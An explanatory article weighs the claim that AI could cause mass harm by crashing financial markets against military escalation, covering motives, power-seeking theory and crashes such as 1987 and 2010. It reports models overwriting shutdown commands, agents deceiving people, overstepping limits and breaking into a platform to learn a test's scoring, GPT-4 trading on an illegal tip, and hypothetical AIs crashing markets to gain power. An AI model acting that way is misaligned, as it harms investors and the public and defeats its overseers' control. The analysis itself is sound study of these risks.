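# Could AI harm humanity by crashing financial markets? The scenario compared with military escalation

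## What is the scenario, and who has proposed it?

Banks, funds and private investors increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) make financial decisions, such as what to buy, whom to lend to and when to sell. Some writers and officials have warned that an AI with this kind of control could crash markets and thereby hurt many people. The warning often appears alongside an older, more familiar one, that an AI could start or worsen a war.

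In this scenario, an AI causes a market crash or financial crisis that harms people on a large scale. The claim is that this is more likely than AI causing large-scale harm through military escalation, meaning a step-by-step increase in the violence of a conflict between states, up to nuclear war. All of this is conjecture. Nobody has documented an AI crashing a market in order to hurt people. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, the economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) knew of no significant crisis caused by AI and looked to older trading algorithms for evidence instead.

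The claim that the market scenario is more likely concerns only probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists several meanings of "risk", including the probability of a bad event and that probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-made financial crisis has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, while an AI-made nuclear war has a 0.1% chance and would kill a billion. The crisis is a hundred times more likely, but the war accounts for a hundred times as many expected deaths (a million against 10,000), so someone could accept the claim and still think that governments should worry more about the war.

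### From a fall in prices to a crisis

A market crash is a sudden, large fall in the prices of shares, bonds or other assets. A flash crash happens within minutes and mostly reverses the same day, as in the United States in May 2010. A financial crisis is a breakdown in which banks or markets stop lending, paying or trading normally, so firms cannot borrow to cover wages, households cannot get mortgages, and the wider economy suffers. Crises are much rarer than bad days on the stock exchange. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a count in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43.

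A crash turns into a crisis mainly because of debt. Leverage is the ratio of an investor's assets to its own capital. A fund that buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans has a leverage of 5. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $90 million of shares and still owes $80 million, so its capital has halved to $10 million and its leverage has risen to 9. A lender that insists on a ratio of 5 will now make the fund sell $40 million of shares to pay down the loan. This is called forced selling, which happens when lenders or risk limits require an investor to sell, whatever the price.

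The damage from the sale depends on liquidity, which is how easily a holder can sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. In a liquid market, buyers take the $40 million of shares with little effect on the price. In an illiquid one, the sale pushes the price down again, and lenders demand more cash or collateral from other borrowers who hold the same shares.

Banks have a more severe form of this weakness because they borrow from depositors who can ask for their money at any time, and hold loans that they cannot quickly sell at full price. A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw at once because each fears that the others will, and it can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone.

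Danielsson and Uthemann explain why these troubles occur together. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, financial institutions try to make as much profit as they can. On the remaining day they try to survive by hoarding cash, calling in loans and selling whatever they can. The two economists find the same weaknesses behind almost every financial crisis since 1763: too much leverage, a rush into the most liquid assets, and a system so opaque that in bad times nobody knows which institutions to trust. They expect AI to amplify these weaknesses rather than add new ones.

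A fall in share prices can do little damage to the wider economy if the weaknesses do not take hold. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The next morning the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to supply cash to the financial system. This was a form of backstop, a term that covers emergency lending, asset purchases and guarantees by a central bank or government. The big banks stayed open, and the American economy kept growing through 1988. Danielsson and Uthemann blame algorithmic trading for the crash. If they are right, machines have already caused a record fall in share prices, and it did little harm to people who owned no shares.

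### Aim, means and by-product

People who warn that AI could crash financial markets often conflate three cases that have little in common beyond falling prices. An AI, or the people directing it, may want the damage itself. They may instead use the crash to get something else, such as profit, power or a distraction. Or the crash may be a by-product that nobody wanted.

James Rickards, an American lawyer and investment adviser, combines all three in an imagined collapse in his 2024 book *MoneyGPT*. He described it in an interview, Financial Sense's *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024). A team of hedge fund traders bets on falling prices and then tries to make them fall, so for these traders the crash is a means. A Chinese cyber warfare unit hacks into a large broker's order system, and its aim is to destroy American wealth. AI systems that manage other people's money then respond to the falling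 market by selling everything. Their selling is a by-product, and it spreads the panic further than either group could. Rickards stresses that there is "no mastermind" and that the groups don't know about one another.

These differences affect how bad a crash could get. A trader who bets on a crash needs the exchange to reopen and the losers to stay solvent, or nobody will pay out the winnings. This roughly limits the damage a profit-seeker would want, but not the damage sought by an attacker whose goal is to cause harm. When the crash is a by-product, nobody is trying to cause it, so there is nobody to deter.

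Who or what is at fault is a separate matter. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, while a misused AI does what a hostile person, group or state tells it to. Danielsson and Uthemann similarly distinguish "misalignment" from "malicious use", although their malicious users are mostly well-funded market players who chase profit and care little about the consequences. One of their examples, the Hunt brothers' attempt to corner the silver market in the late 1970s, predates AI trading by decades.

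A by-product crash may involve neither kind of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, treats the 2010 flash crash as a small example of harm from systems reacting to one another, with no single AI pursuing a harmful goal. Rickards's publisher likewise describes the danger in *MoneyGPT* as AI that will "function exactly as intended". A crash could also result from plain error. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists economic collapse through mismanaged financial infrastructure as a possible result of AI mistakes, which it treats separately from misuse. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

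| | Misaligned AI | Misused AI | AI doing what an honest owner asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash as aim** | An AI wants to weaken the people who might switch it off | A state orders an AI to wreck a rival's markets | Does not arise |
| **Crash as means** | An AI with orders to earn money lawfully starts a panic and bets on it | Criminals bet on a fall, then have an AI spread false news | Does not arise |
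| **Crash as by-product** | An AI secretly raising money for its own ends sells so much that prices collapse | An AI that robs a bank for a thief sets off a run | Thousands of AIs follow the same sensible rule and sell together |

A collapse in the share prices of AI companies is a different scenario, because human investors could cause it without any AI taking part. They may decide that they have overpaid for those companies, and the rest of the market may fall too. Rickards believes that AI shares are in a bubble but says that his book is about something else.

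Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a much-discussed essay published in February, is harder to classify. The investment research firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, AI works so well that companies lay off many office workers. Those workers spend less and risk defaulting on their mortgages, and companies respond by buying more AI. By June 2028 the S&P 500 index of large American companies is down 38% and unemployment is 10.2%. The chipmaker Nvidia reports record revenue even as the economy deteriorates, so the crash is not an AI bubble bursting. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped push the market down that week.

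The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, arguing that new technology spreads slowly at first and then levels off, that rising computing costs would limit how many workers AI could replace, and that cheaper production raises real incomes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). In Citrini's story, AI causes the crisis as a by-product, through its effects on the labour market. The dispute therefore offers little evidence about what an AI could do by trading, hacking or deceiving investors.

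### Who has said what

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, told the Guardian in November 2023 that AI could cause a "catastrophic" financial crisis, though one that would not destroy civilisation directly. CARE, a British Christian charity, summarised his remarks in *Yuval Noah Harari says AI has potential to cause 'catastrophic' financial crisis*. He thought finance well suited to AI because "it's only data", and feared that AI would build financial systems that only AI could understand. The summary compares this with the crisis of 2007–08 and its collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that banks cut into slices and sold. Few people understood them, and regulators policed them poorly. Harari made the same point to the International Monetary Fund in 2024, saying that AIs might invent financial devices that no human being could understand, let alone regulate. He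 describes a crash that happens by accident, without any person or machine setting out to cause it.

Rickards's story of the traders, the hackers and the selling machines mixes intent and accident. He also makes the most direct comparison between the crash and a war, with a whole chapter of *MoneyGPT* on nuclear conflict. He told Financial Sense that the crash could happen tomorrow and was probably "just a matter of time". He also warned that AI on both sides of a war could speed up escalation until nobody had time to back down, and he urged the Pentagon to keep AI out of the chain of decisions that leads to a nuclear launch. He gave no odds for either event, so he can't be cited on which is likelier. He treats the war as the worse of the two, but the bluntest wording of that ranking is the headline of Durden's *A Stock Market Crash Is Bad But Nuclear Annihilation Is Far Worse* (2024), which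 may be an editor's wording rather than his.

*Where will AI strike first?* (Thomas, 2026), an article in The Spectator, comes closer to ranking scenarios by probability. It lists candidates for "the AI version of Chernobyl" and puts a market meltdown first, as the "frontrunner" for many of those who expect AI to end badly. In this scenario, also an accident, an ambiguous headline triggers a wave of selling by AI trading systems, and humans join in. The article ranks this above a military scenario in which armies might respond to a faked video of a world leader declaring war before anyone could check it.

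Still, this is weak support. Thomas doesn't name any of the people who think this scenario is the most likely to come first, and he gives no source for his statement that AI trading systems all learn from the same data. He was asking which disaster would come first, and the first could easily be a mild one. He himself bet instead on the collapse of the film, television and video-game industries, which he called "near-certain".

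*Labor participation is a high priority AI alignment risk*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that economic harm from AI is far more probable than the dramatic catastrophes people usually discuss, but it is about lost jobs. None of these writers makes the full claim that AI could cause mass harm by crashing financial markets and that this is more probable than war.

Officials have been more cautious. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), a research paper that does not state policy, gives weapons and financial systems as examples of what an AI would have to control before it could threaten humanity's existence. The AI would also have to defeat any safeguards. According to the paper, the harm could come from a misaligned model pursuing a dangerous goal, such as gathering power, or from unintended side effects. The paper does not rank weapons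 against finance, and it reports that many experts think such a threat to humanity is very unlikely.

Central bankers and legislators write mainly about accidents. They worry about correlated behaviour, in which many traders or AI agents do the same thing at the same time, whatever the reason. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as placing trades.) Herding is the narrower case in which traders ignore their own information to follow others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions, so that they act alike under stress and amplify the shock, which can then make it harder and more expensive for ordinary businesses to raise money.

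The subject has since become more pressing because the public has begun to use such agents. Most of them run on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained to predict text. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of LLM traders' robustness and security, the retail broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents trading in them by September 2026. In mid-2026 the Bank of England warned publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the country's chief markets regulator 13 questions about correlated trading and herding. According to the study, an attacker who took over even a small fraction of these agents might also set off a flash crash deliberately, starting with stocks that few people trade.

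Hardly anyone outside fiction describes a misaligned AI that crashes markets because it wants people to suffer. *AI Goes Rogue*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes something close to this, an artificial general intelligence that could "crash markets, launch missiles" and fake messages. But it dismisses as speculation the idea that such a machine will emerge from existing systems, and says the danger for now is hostile people.

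Both scenarios have appeared in fiction. In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), a hedge fund's trading program profits from human fear, and the plot leads into the flash crash of 2010. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Harris's program is closer to a risk that regulators take seriously, since the Bank of England has warned that trading models may learn to profit from market stress.

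## Why would an AI want markets to crash?

Unless a crash is a by-product, the AI or the person directing it must in some sense want it to happen. An AI can want something in this sense without having feelings. In the essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, the blogger Holden Karnofsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which calculated where each move might lead and preferred the moves that made checkmate more likely. It aimed at checkmate without desiring it the way a person desires food. By that standard, an AI wants a crash if it chooses actions because they make a crash more likely.

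People have suggested four main reasons an AI might want markets to crash. It could profit from the crash, its goals could have drifted, a hostile person could have ordered it to cause one, or it could be seeking power.

### Profit

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, imagined two AI traders. Jonathan Hall is a former trader who was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the whole financial system. The first AI, Val, works out what an asset is worth and buys when the price is too low. The second, Flo, studies other traders and tries to predict what they are about to buy or sell. If an asset is already cheap but Flo expects more selling, Flo sells too, and the price falls even further below the asset's value.

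Val loses money when supply and demand shift suddenly, but Flo can gain. Hall asked why Flo would not then try to make such shifts more likely, or larger. In the extreme case it might learn that unstable markets bring the biggest profits, and amplify any shock that came along. Its owners might see no sign of this on a normal day. The argument has four steps:

1. Some trading strategies earn more when prices move violently.
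2. An AI trained to maximise profit can discover this.
3. Its own trades can make prices move more violently.
4. Neither its training nor its supervisors stop it.

A trader can profit from a crash by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. A trader who sells a million borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back at $35 makes $15 million, less costs. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) says that traders have deliberately created stress in the past because anyone who knows it is coming can profit, and cites the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

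An AI's ability to discover this depends on what it learns from. Prices swing wildly for a few minutes or days often enough to give a trading model plenty of examples. Price records contain few full financial crises, so a model could learn that turbulence is profitable long before it learned that a banking crisis is. Simulated markets might supply more examples of crises, and so might the history books in LLMs' training data. As for the third step, an AI's trades move prices a lot only if they are large for the market or if other traders follow.

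Hall was cautiously optimistic about stopping such an AI. Human traders already face the same temptation, and British regulators restrain them with rules against market abuse. He suggested that firms could train an AI on the rulebook, much as the AI company Anthropic has trained models to follow a written "constitution". Firms would have to repeat the training to keep the model from forgetting it. They would also have to test whether the AI valued obeying the rules or only avoiding detection. Such tests matter because, in one experiment, GPT-4 traded on an illegal tip after researchers had told it that insider trading was unacceptable.

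Hall's idea reappeared in an April 2025 paper on AI by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which wrote that advanced models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The paper gave no real or experimental example of a model doing this. It cites Hall, but for the related point that a market full of AI traders could be more efficient yet cope worse with shocks.

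The Bank's other evidence, on how firms were using AI, was mostly reassuring. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms and hedge funds told the Bank that they were experimenting with neural networks that could trade by themselves. In many markets, though, they lacked enough good data to train them, and the networks already in use mostly ran inside rules-based systems with a person involved. Hall had described his speech as an extended thought experiment, not an account of anything he was seeing in the market. The Bank's warning is closer to a restatement of his idea by the committee he sat on than to independent support for it.

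An AI seeking profit would normally prefer volatile markets to a collapse, because traders who go bankrupt can't pay what they owe it. Danielsson and Uthemann raise one exception, asking how anyone could stop an AI from deliberately setting off bank runs or waves of forced selling to trigger a government bailout that benefits its owner. Governments rescue banks only when the danger looks serious, so this AI would have a reason to cause a real crisis. They pose this as a question for regulators and don't claim that it has happened.

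### Drift

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned central bankers in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that AI agents might all respond to the same trigger and so amplify volatility, especially if their objectives "drift from original goals or public policy objectives". This could lead an agent to want a crash only if its goal changed after its owner set it, turmoil served the new goal, and nobody noticed in time.

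An AI's goals can plausibly change. Hall described how a neural network that keeps learning can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A trading agent could lose its training against market abuse this way. He added that agents trading with one another can change what the others learn, including their goals.

It is much less clear why the new goal should favour a crash. An agent that has drifted might just as well trade too little or pile up cash. Drift makes agents harder to predict, but it doesn't push them towards any particular outcome. Breeden was concerned that drifting agents would make a bad day worse, not that they would seek a crash. The part of her phrase about public policy objectives doesn't require misaligned AI, since an agent can depart from those objectives while doing exactly what its owner wants. She also said that trading firms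 mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. An agent that only does research has no money to trade with, whatever its goals.

A goal can also be wrong from the start. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that beat human players at a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Its instructions did not forbid this. They suggest that an AI that forecasts a system and has some control over it might manipulate the system to fit its forecasts. If so, a model rewarded for predicting market falls would have a reason to cause one, even if its goals did not include money or power. This is a more direct route to a crash than drift, but a firm can prevent it fairly easily by not letting the forecasting model place the trades.

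### Orders from people

In the simplest case, a criminal or a hostile government instructs an AI to crash markets, and the AI needs no motive of its own.

Danielsson and Uthemann call this malicious use, one of four channels through which they think AI could destabilise finance. Another is misinformed use, in which people come to trust an AI's confident advice about rare events on which it has almost no data. The third, misalignment, includes cases in which several AIs go wrong together, for instance by fixing prices. The last is market structure. Because a few companies supply most of the models and data, many firms see risks the same way and buy and sell at the same time. Misinformed use and market structure can destabilise finance even if no one wants a crash.

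The economists Danielsson and Uthemann expect the most common malicious users to be employees of financial firms who stay within the law while using AI to find profitable loopholes. An operator could also bet on market stress and then have the AI create it. Other malicious users include rogue traders, criminals, and terrorists and states that want social disorder. Danielsson and Uthemann write that states regard attacks on the financial system as part of their arsenal.

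This argument requires a person who wants the crash, an AI that obeys, and a method that works. It is easy to believe that terrorists would want a crash. It is less obvious that a state would, because a government that sells goods to its rival, or keeps savings there, would share the losses. The motive is probably strongest for a state that sanctions or war have already cut off from the rival's economy.

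Getting an AI to comply is not much of an obstacle. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) noted that these models were becoming more capable, cost less to run than proprietary ones, and had safeguards that users could more easily disable or remove. The main uncertainty is therefore how the AI would crash the markets. Of the four motives, this one requires the least speculation about AI, because some people already want to damage an enemy's economy.

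### Power

The remaining motive is the one that people who worry about AI takeover usually have in mind. It rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Whether an AI's job is to cure a disease or sell televisions, it will fail if someone switches it off, and it will probably do better with more money and more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the idea in 2012, and *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual sub-goals, which also include becoming more intelligent and preventing changes to one's present goals. Karnofsky takes the idea furthest, arguing that controlling the whole world would help with almost any aim, so powerful AIs with unintended aims would probably cause disaster unless developers took specific countermeasures.

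The argument that a misaligned AI would crash markets depends on the claims that it would pursue power even at great cost to people and that a crash would give it more power. Philosophers have mostly debated the first claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might have competing concerns too. Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, but he knows of no case where the goals were nearly wrong enough to suggest that an AI would sacrifice humanity for power.

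Thorstad also put a famous thought experiment to GPT-4o, asking whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still break rules when acting under pressure. Thorstad's objection is also weaker against a crash than against a takeover. Some people do rob banks, and an AI that crashed a market to raise money would be more like his bank robber than like a would-be ruler of the world.

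Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A market crash might help an AI that needs weak governments and hurt one that needs new data centres, so knowing that both want power doesn't tell us whether either would want a crash.

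Experiments have found behaviour that resembles a small part of the theory. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of some claims about scheming AI, describes a test in which researchers told models to shut themselves down partway through a set of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to, though this is far from attacking an economy. *Institutional AI* cites a review that found strong evidence of AIs exploiting loopholes in their tasks but no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking, and suggests that today's systems may not be sophisticated enough for it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes the view that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but do change what researchers have to demonstrate.

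The claim that a crash would give an AI power has received less attention. There are three versions of it, all conjecture. In one, the crash weakens the institutions that might restrain the AI. This has some basis, since the Bank of England warned in November that rising public debts were leaving governments less able to respond to shocks. But a crisis can also strengthen governments, so the AI could end up facing authorities with emergency powers. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how, in severe crises, political leaders take charge, parliaments hold emergency sessions, and courts and politicians accept the suspension of ordinary law.

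In another version, the AI crashes markets as a distraction. The crisis would occupy finance ministers, but not the people best placed to switch off the AI, who work for its developer or for the data centre that runs it. Investigators would also examine trading records, which could expose an AI that caused the crash by trading.

In the third version, the AI buys assets cheaply after the crash. If it holds $1 billion in cash and shares fall by 40%, it can buy shares that cost $1.67 billion before the crash. It makes $667 million if prices recover fully. So it needs the market to fall and then recover, and property rights to survive the crash. It would gain most from a deep but brief crash, which is also the kind that does the least harm to everyone else.

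### Why a crash would usually cost an AI more than it gained

The main objection to the power motive also applies to much of the profit motive. For now, an AI that wants resources has to get them from the human economy. It depends on people to make its chips and maintain the grid that supplies its electricity, and someone pays for both out of revenue or with money raised from investors. A crash lowers the value of whatever the AI owns and makes that money harder to raise. An AI that plans ahead should therefore usually prefer markets to keep working.

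The objection gets stronger as the AI industry borrows more, because an AI would lose more from a crash that closed the bond market. According to the Bank of England, the companies that build the largest data centres will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all new bonds worldwide from borrowers with good credit ratings. Breeden said in June that cash flow and share capital had paid for most AI infrastructure until then, but that debt was growing quickly. Some AI companies also lend to one another, so trouble at one can spread to the rest. AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November, when investors reconsidered the scale and cost of AI investment, and some weaker AI-related borrowers had to pay much more for credit.

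Suppose an AI controls $1 billion of shares through a company and has sold another $200 million of shares short. If the market falls by 40%, it loses $400 million on the first position and makes $80 million on the second, so it is $320 million worse off. To break even, it would need short positions as large as its holdings, and this doesn't count any computing power it loses because a data centre never gets built.

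The objection doesn't apply to every AI, though. The most obvious exception is an AI with a short position much larger than everything else it owns. A hedge fund's trading agent could easily be in that situation, since it has no data centres of its own and may be judged only by the fund's profit.

Some AIs may also be indifferent to the future. The objection assumes that an AI cares about the resources it will have in five years, but an agent told to maximise this quarter's profit has no reason to care whether anyone can finance a chip factory next year. Many agents today work on a single task and then stop, and for them this is probably the most realistic exception. The motive in this case is again profit, which has a weaker link to lasting damage.

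A human sponsor could also remove the dependence. If a government pays for an AI's chips and power out of its own budget, a crash in a rival country may do the AI little harm. The AI is then obeying a hostile state rather than seeking power for itself, and whether a crash serves that state depends on its own exposure to the rival's economy.

Finally, an AI with its own power stations, factories and robots might not need the human economy at all. It would have little to lose from a crash, but it would also have much less need for the money or cheap assets that a crash might bring. No existing AI is anywhere near this self-sufficient.

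The usual form of the objection also does not account for the difference between depending on the economy and depending on investment in AI. A crash would slow the building of new data centres more than it would shut down old ones, since a bankrupt company's creditors would often keep its computers running or sell them. An AI whose developer planned to replace it with a newer model might therefore gain from a shortage of money for AI, though this is speculative. The objection applies even more strongly to starting a major war, which could destroy chip factories and power stations.

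### Motives in real incidents

AI agents have already broken rules on a large scale. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

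A much larger incident followed in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that they were trying to steal solutions.

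On either account the agents were trying to do well on a test. This fits the profit motive better than the power motive, because a trading firm would judge an AI by its profits. But such an AI wouldn't necessarily try to crash the market. The agents in July targeted the scoring system, and a trading agent that behaved the same way might find it easier to falsify its profits than to move prices. That could ruin the firm without much effect on anyone else.

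In its November record, the Bank of England judged more generally that recent incidents had shown a growing risk of misalignment as agents, alone or in groups, take on more complex tasks with little human involvement. It called for rigorous testing, monitoring and strict control over what agents can access. The Bank discussed these risks under operational risk, alongside cyberattacks and failures at technology suppliers, and did not suggest that any agent had wanted markets to fall.

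## How can trading turn a fall in prices into a crash?

An AI's own trades would normally be a small part of the market, so it could cause a crash by trading only if its selling led many other investors to sell too.

### How one sale forces another

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how many shares people are offering to buy or sell at each price. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares of a company at $50, 2,000 more at $49.90 and 3,000 more at $49.50. A trader who sells 6,000 shares at once uses up all these orders, and the price ends 1% lower. Selling the same shares over a day might hardly move the price, because new buyers would keep arriving.

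Many of the waiting orders belong to market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. They can cancel their orders when trading becomes dangerous, so buyers are often scarcest when other investors most need to sell. One example is S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a set price on a later date. They let investors bet on the whole American stock market, or protect themselves against a fall, in a single trade. According to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*, the orders waiting close to the market price shrank by about 90% in April 2025, when new tariffs alarmed investors. Liquidity in the shares themselves fell by less.

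A fall in prices can then force investors to sell when they had not planned to. Suppose a group of funds holds assets of 100 with capital of 10, and its lenders cap leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, at 10. If prices fall by 2%, the funds have assets of 98 and capital of 8. They can now hold only 80, so they must sell 18. If that sale lowers prices by a further 1%, the remaining 80 are worth 79.2 and the funds' capital falls to 7.2. They can then hold only 72, so they must sell another 7.2. The table continues the example, assuming every unit sold lowers prices by the same fraction.

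| Round | Fall in prices | Assets after the fall | Capital | Assets allowed | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98 | 8 | 80 | 18 |
| 2 | 1% | 79.2 | 7.2 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 71.7 | 6.9 | 69.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 69.0 | 6.8 | 68.1 | 0.9 |

After a few more rounds the sales are negligible. By then the funds have sold about 29, prices have fallen by 3.6% instead of 2%, and the funds have lost almost a third of their capital.

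Whether the loop dies out like this depends on how each forced sale compares with the one before. When the funds lose 1 unit of capital, the assets they may hold fall by 10. The loss has already reduced their assets by 1, so they have to sell the other 9, which is their leverage minus 1. Their sale then lowers prices again. Each forced sale is therefore the previous one multiplied by:

holdings × (leverage − 1) × fractional price drop per unit sold

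In the example, selling 18 lowers prices by 1%, so the result is 80 × 9 × (0.01 ÷ 18) = 0.4. Because this is below 1, each sale forces a smaller one and the selling fades. If the result were above 1, each sale would force a larger one, and in theory the selling would grow without limit. In practice it would stop when the funds had failed, or when investors without debts decided that prices were low enough to buy.

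During the crash, the factor falls as the funds have less left to sell, and rises if buyers withdraw. In the example, it would reach 1 if the first sale of 18 lowered prices by 2.5% instead of 1%. If buyers withdrew on the scale of April 2025, and each sale moved prices ten times as far as in the original example, the factor would be 4.

For investors with no debts, leverage is 1 and the factor is zero, since no lender can make them sell. But investors can also bind themselves to a rule that makes them sell when prices fall, as many American institutions had done by 1987.

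### October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy meant to protect pension funds and other large investors from falling markets. A computer model calculated how much an investor should hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. As prices fell, the investor had to move out of shares, usually by selling stock index futures because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares themselves. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a member of the official inquiry's staff, says the strategy covered $60–90 billion of shares. That was roughly 2% of the American market.

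The inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), traced the start of the fall to ordinary news. On 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Prices fell, so the insurers had to sell. On 19 October, the day of the Dow's record fall, they sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. One institution sold in 13 waves of nearly $100 million each. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

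The insurers' sales that day came to less than 0.2% of the value of all American shares, but the sales that other traders expected from them probably mattered as much. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold $20–30 billion over those few days, far more than they managed to sell. Hedge funds and other aggressive traders could predict this selling and sold first. Only 3% of American shares changed hands, but the market lost about $1 trillion in value.

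Portfolio insurance had also made the market more fragile before the crash. Pension fund managers who used it typically bought more shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell. Any one of them could have done so, but not all of them at once. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity".

Investigators disagreed less about the insurers' role than their headline figures suggest. The task force put the insurers' share of futures trading on 19 October at over 40%, while a study by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, put it at 12–24%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*. The task force's figure excludes trades by market makers, and its data give 21% when those trades are included.

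The crash came closest to becoming a financial crisis the next day. Rumours spread that a clearinghouse, which guarantees trades if one side fails to pay, was in trouble. Two investment banks waited until late afternoon for payments of about $1.5 billion. The rumours were false, but the task force thought a widespread breakdown of credit had been quite possible for a time. Companies then announced that they would buy back their own shares. These announcements and the Federal Reserve's promise of cash helped prices start rising again.

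The 1987 crash is good evidence that a simple trading rule can help cause a record fall in prices if enough investors follow it, even though none of them wants that outcome. It is weaker evidence about what one trader could do, because the largest seller among the insurers sold $1.7 billion of shares and futures alongside many other sellers, in a market that had already been falling for days.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

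A single firm played a much larger part in the flash crash of 2010. The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written with staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

Share prices had been falling all day because of bad economic news from Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders for E-Mini contracts, the main S&P 500 futures, had shrunk from $6 billion to $2.7 billion, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline from the financial industry association SIFMA. Two minutes later an investment firm began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a $75 billion portfolio from further losses.

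The firm used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell about 900 in the next. If it traded 50,000, the algorithm would try to sell 4,500. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, a 2010 blog post, points out that the firm's own selling increased the volume of trading, which made the algorithm sell faster.

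High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, also raised trading volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. So trading was very heavy even though hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. Prices fell by 1.7% in those seconds, and the remaining buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's total.

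The Dow fell 573 points, or 5.5%, in the five minutes to 2:47 p.m., as Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the Senate. This left it 9.2% below the previous day's close. By then an automatic rule had paused futures trading for five seconds, and share prices soon rebounded almost as quickly as they had fallen.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the futures trade, pointed out that the firm's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the firm was selling. The second figure is weak evidence of the order's effect, because the firm had told its algorithm to aim for 9%. Much of the other volume also came from traders who resold what they had bought within seconds. But CME Group was right that the market was already in trouble. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), also found "no one culprit" and noted that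 sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

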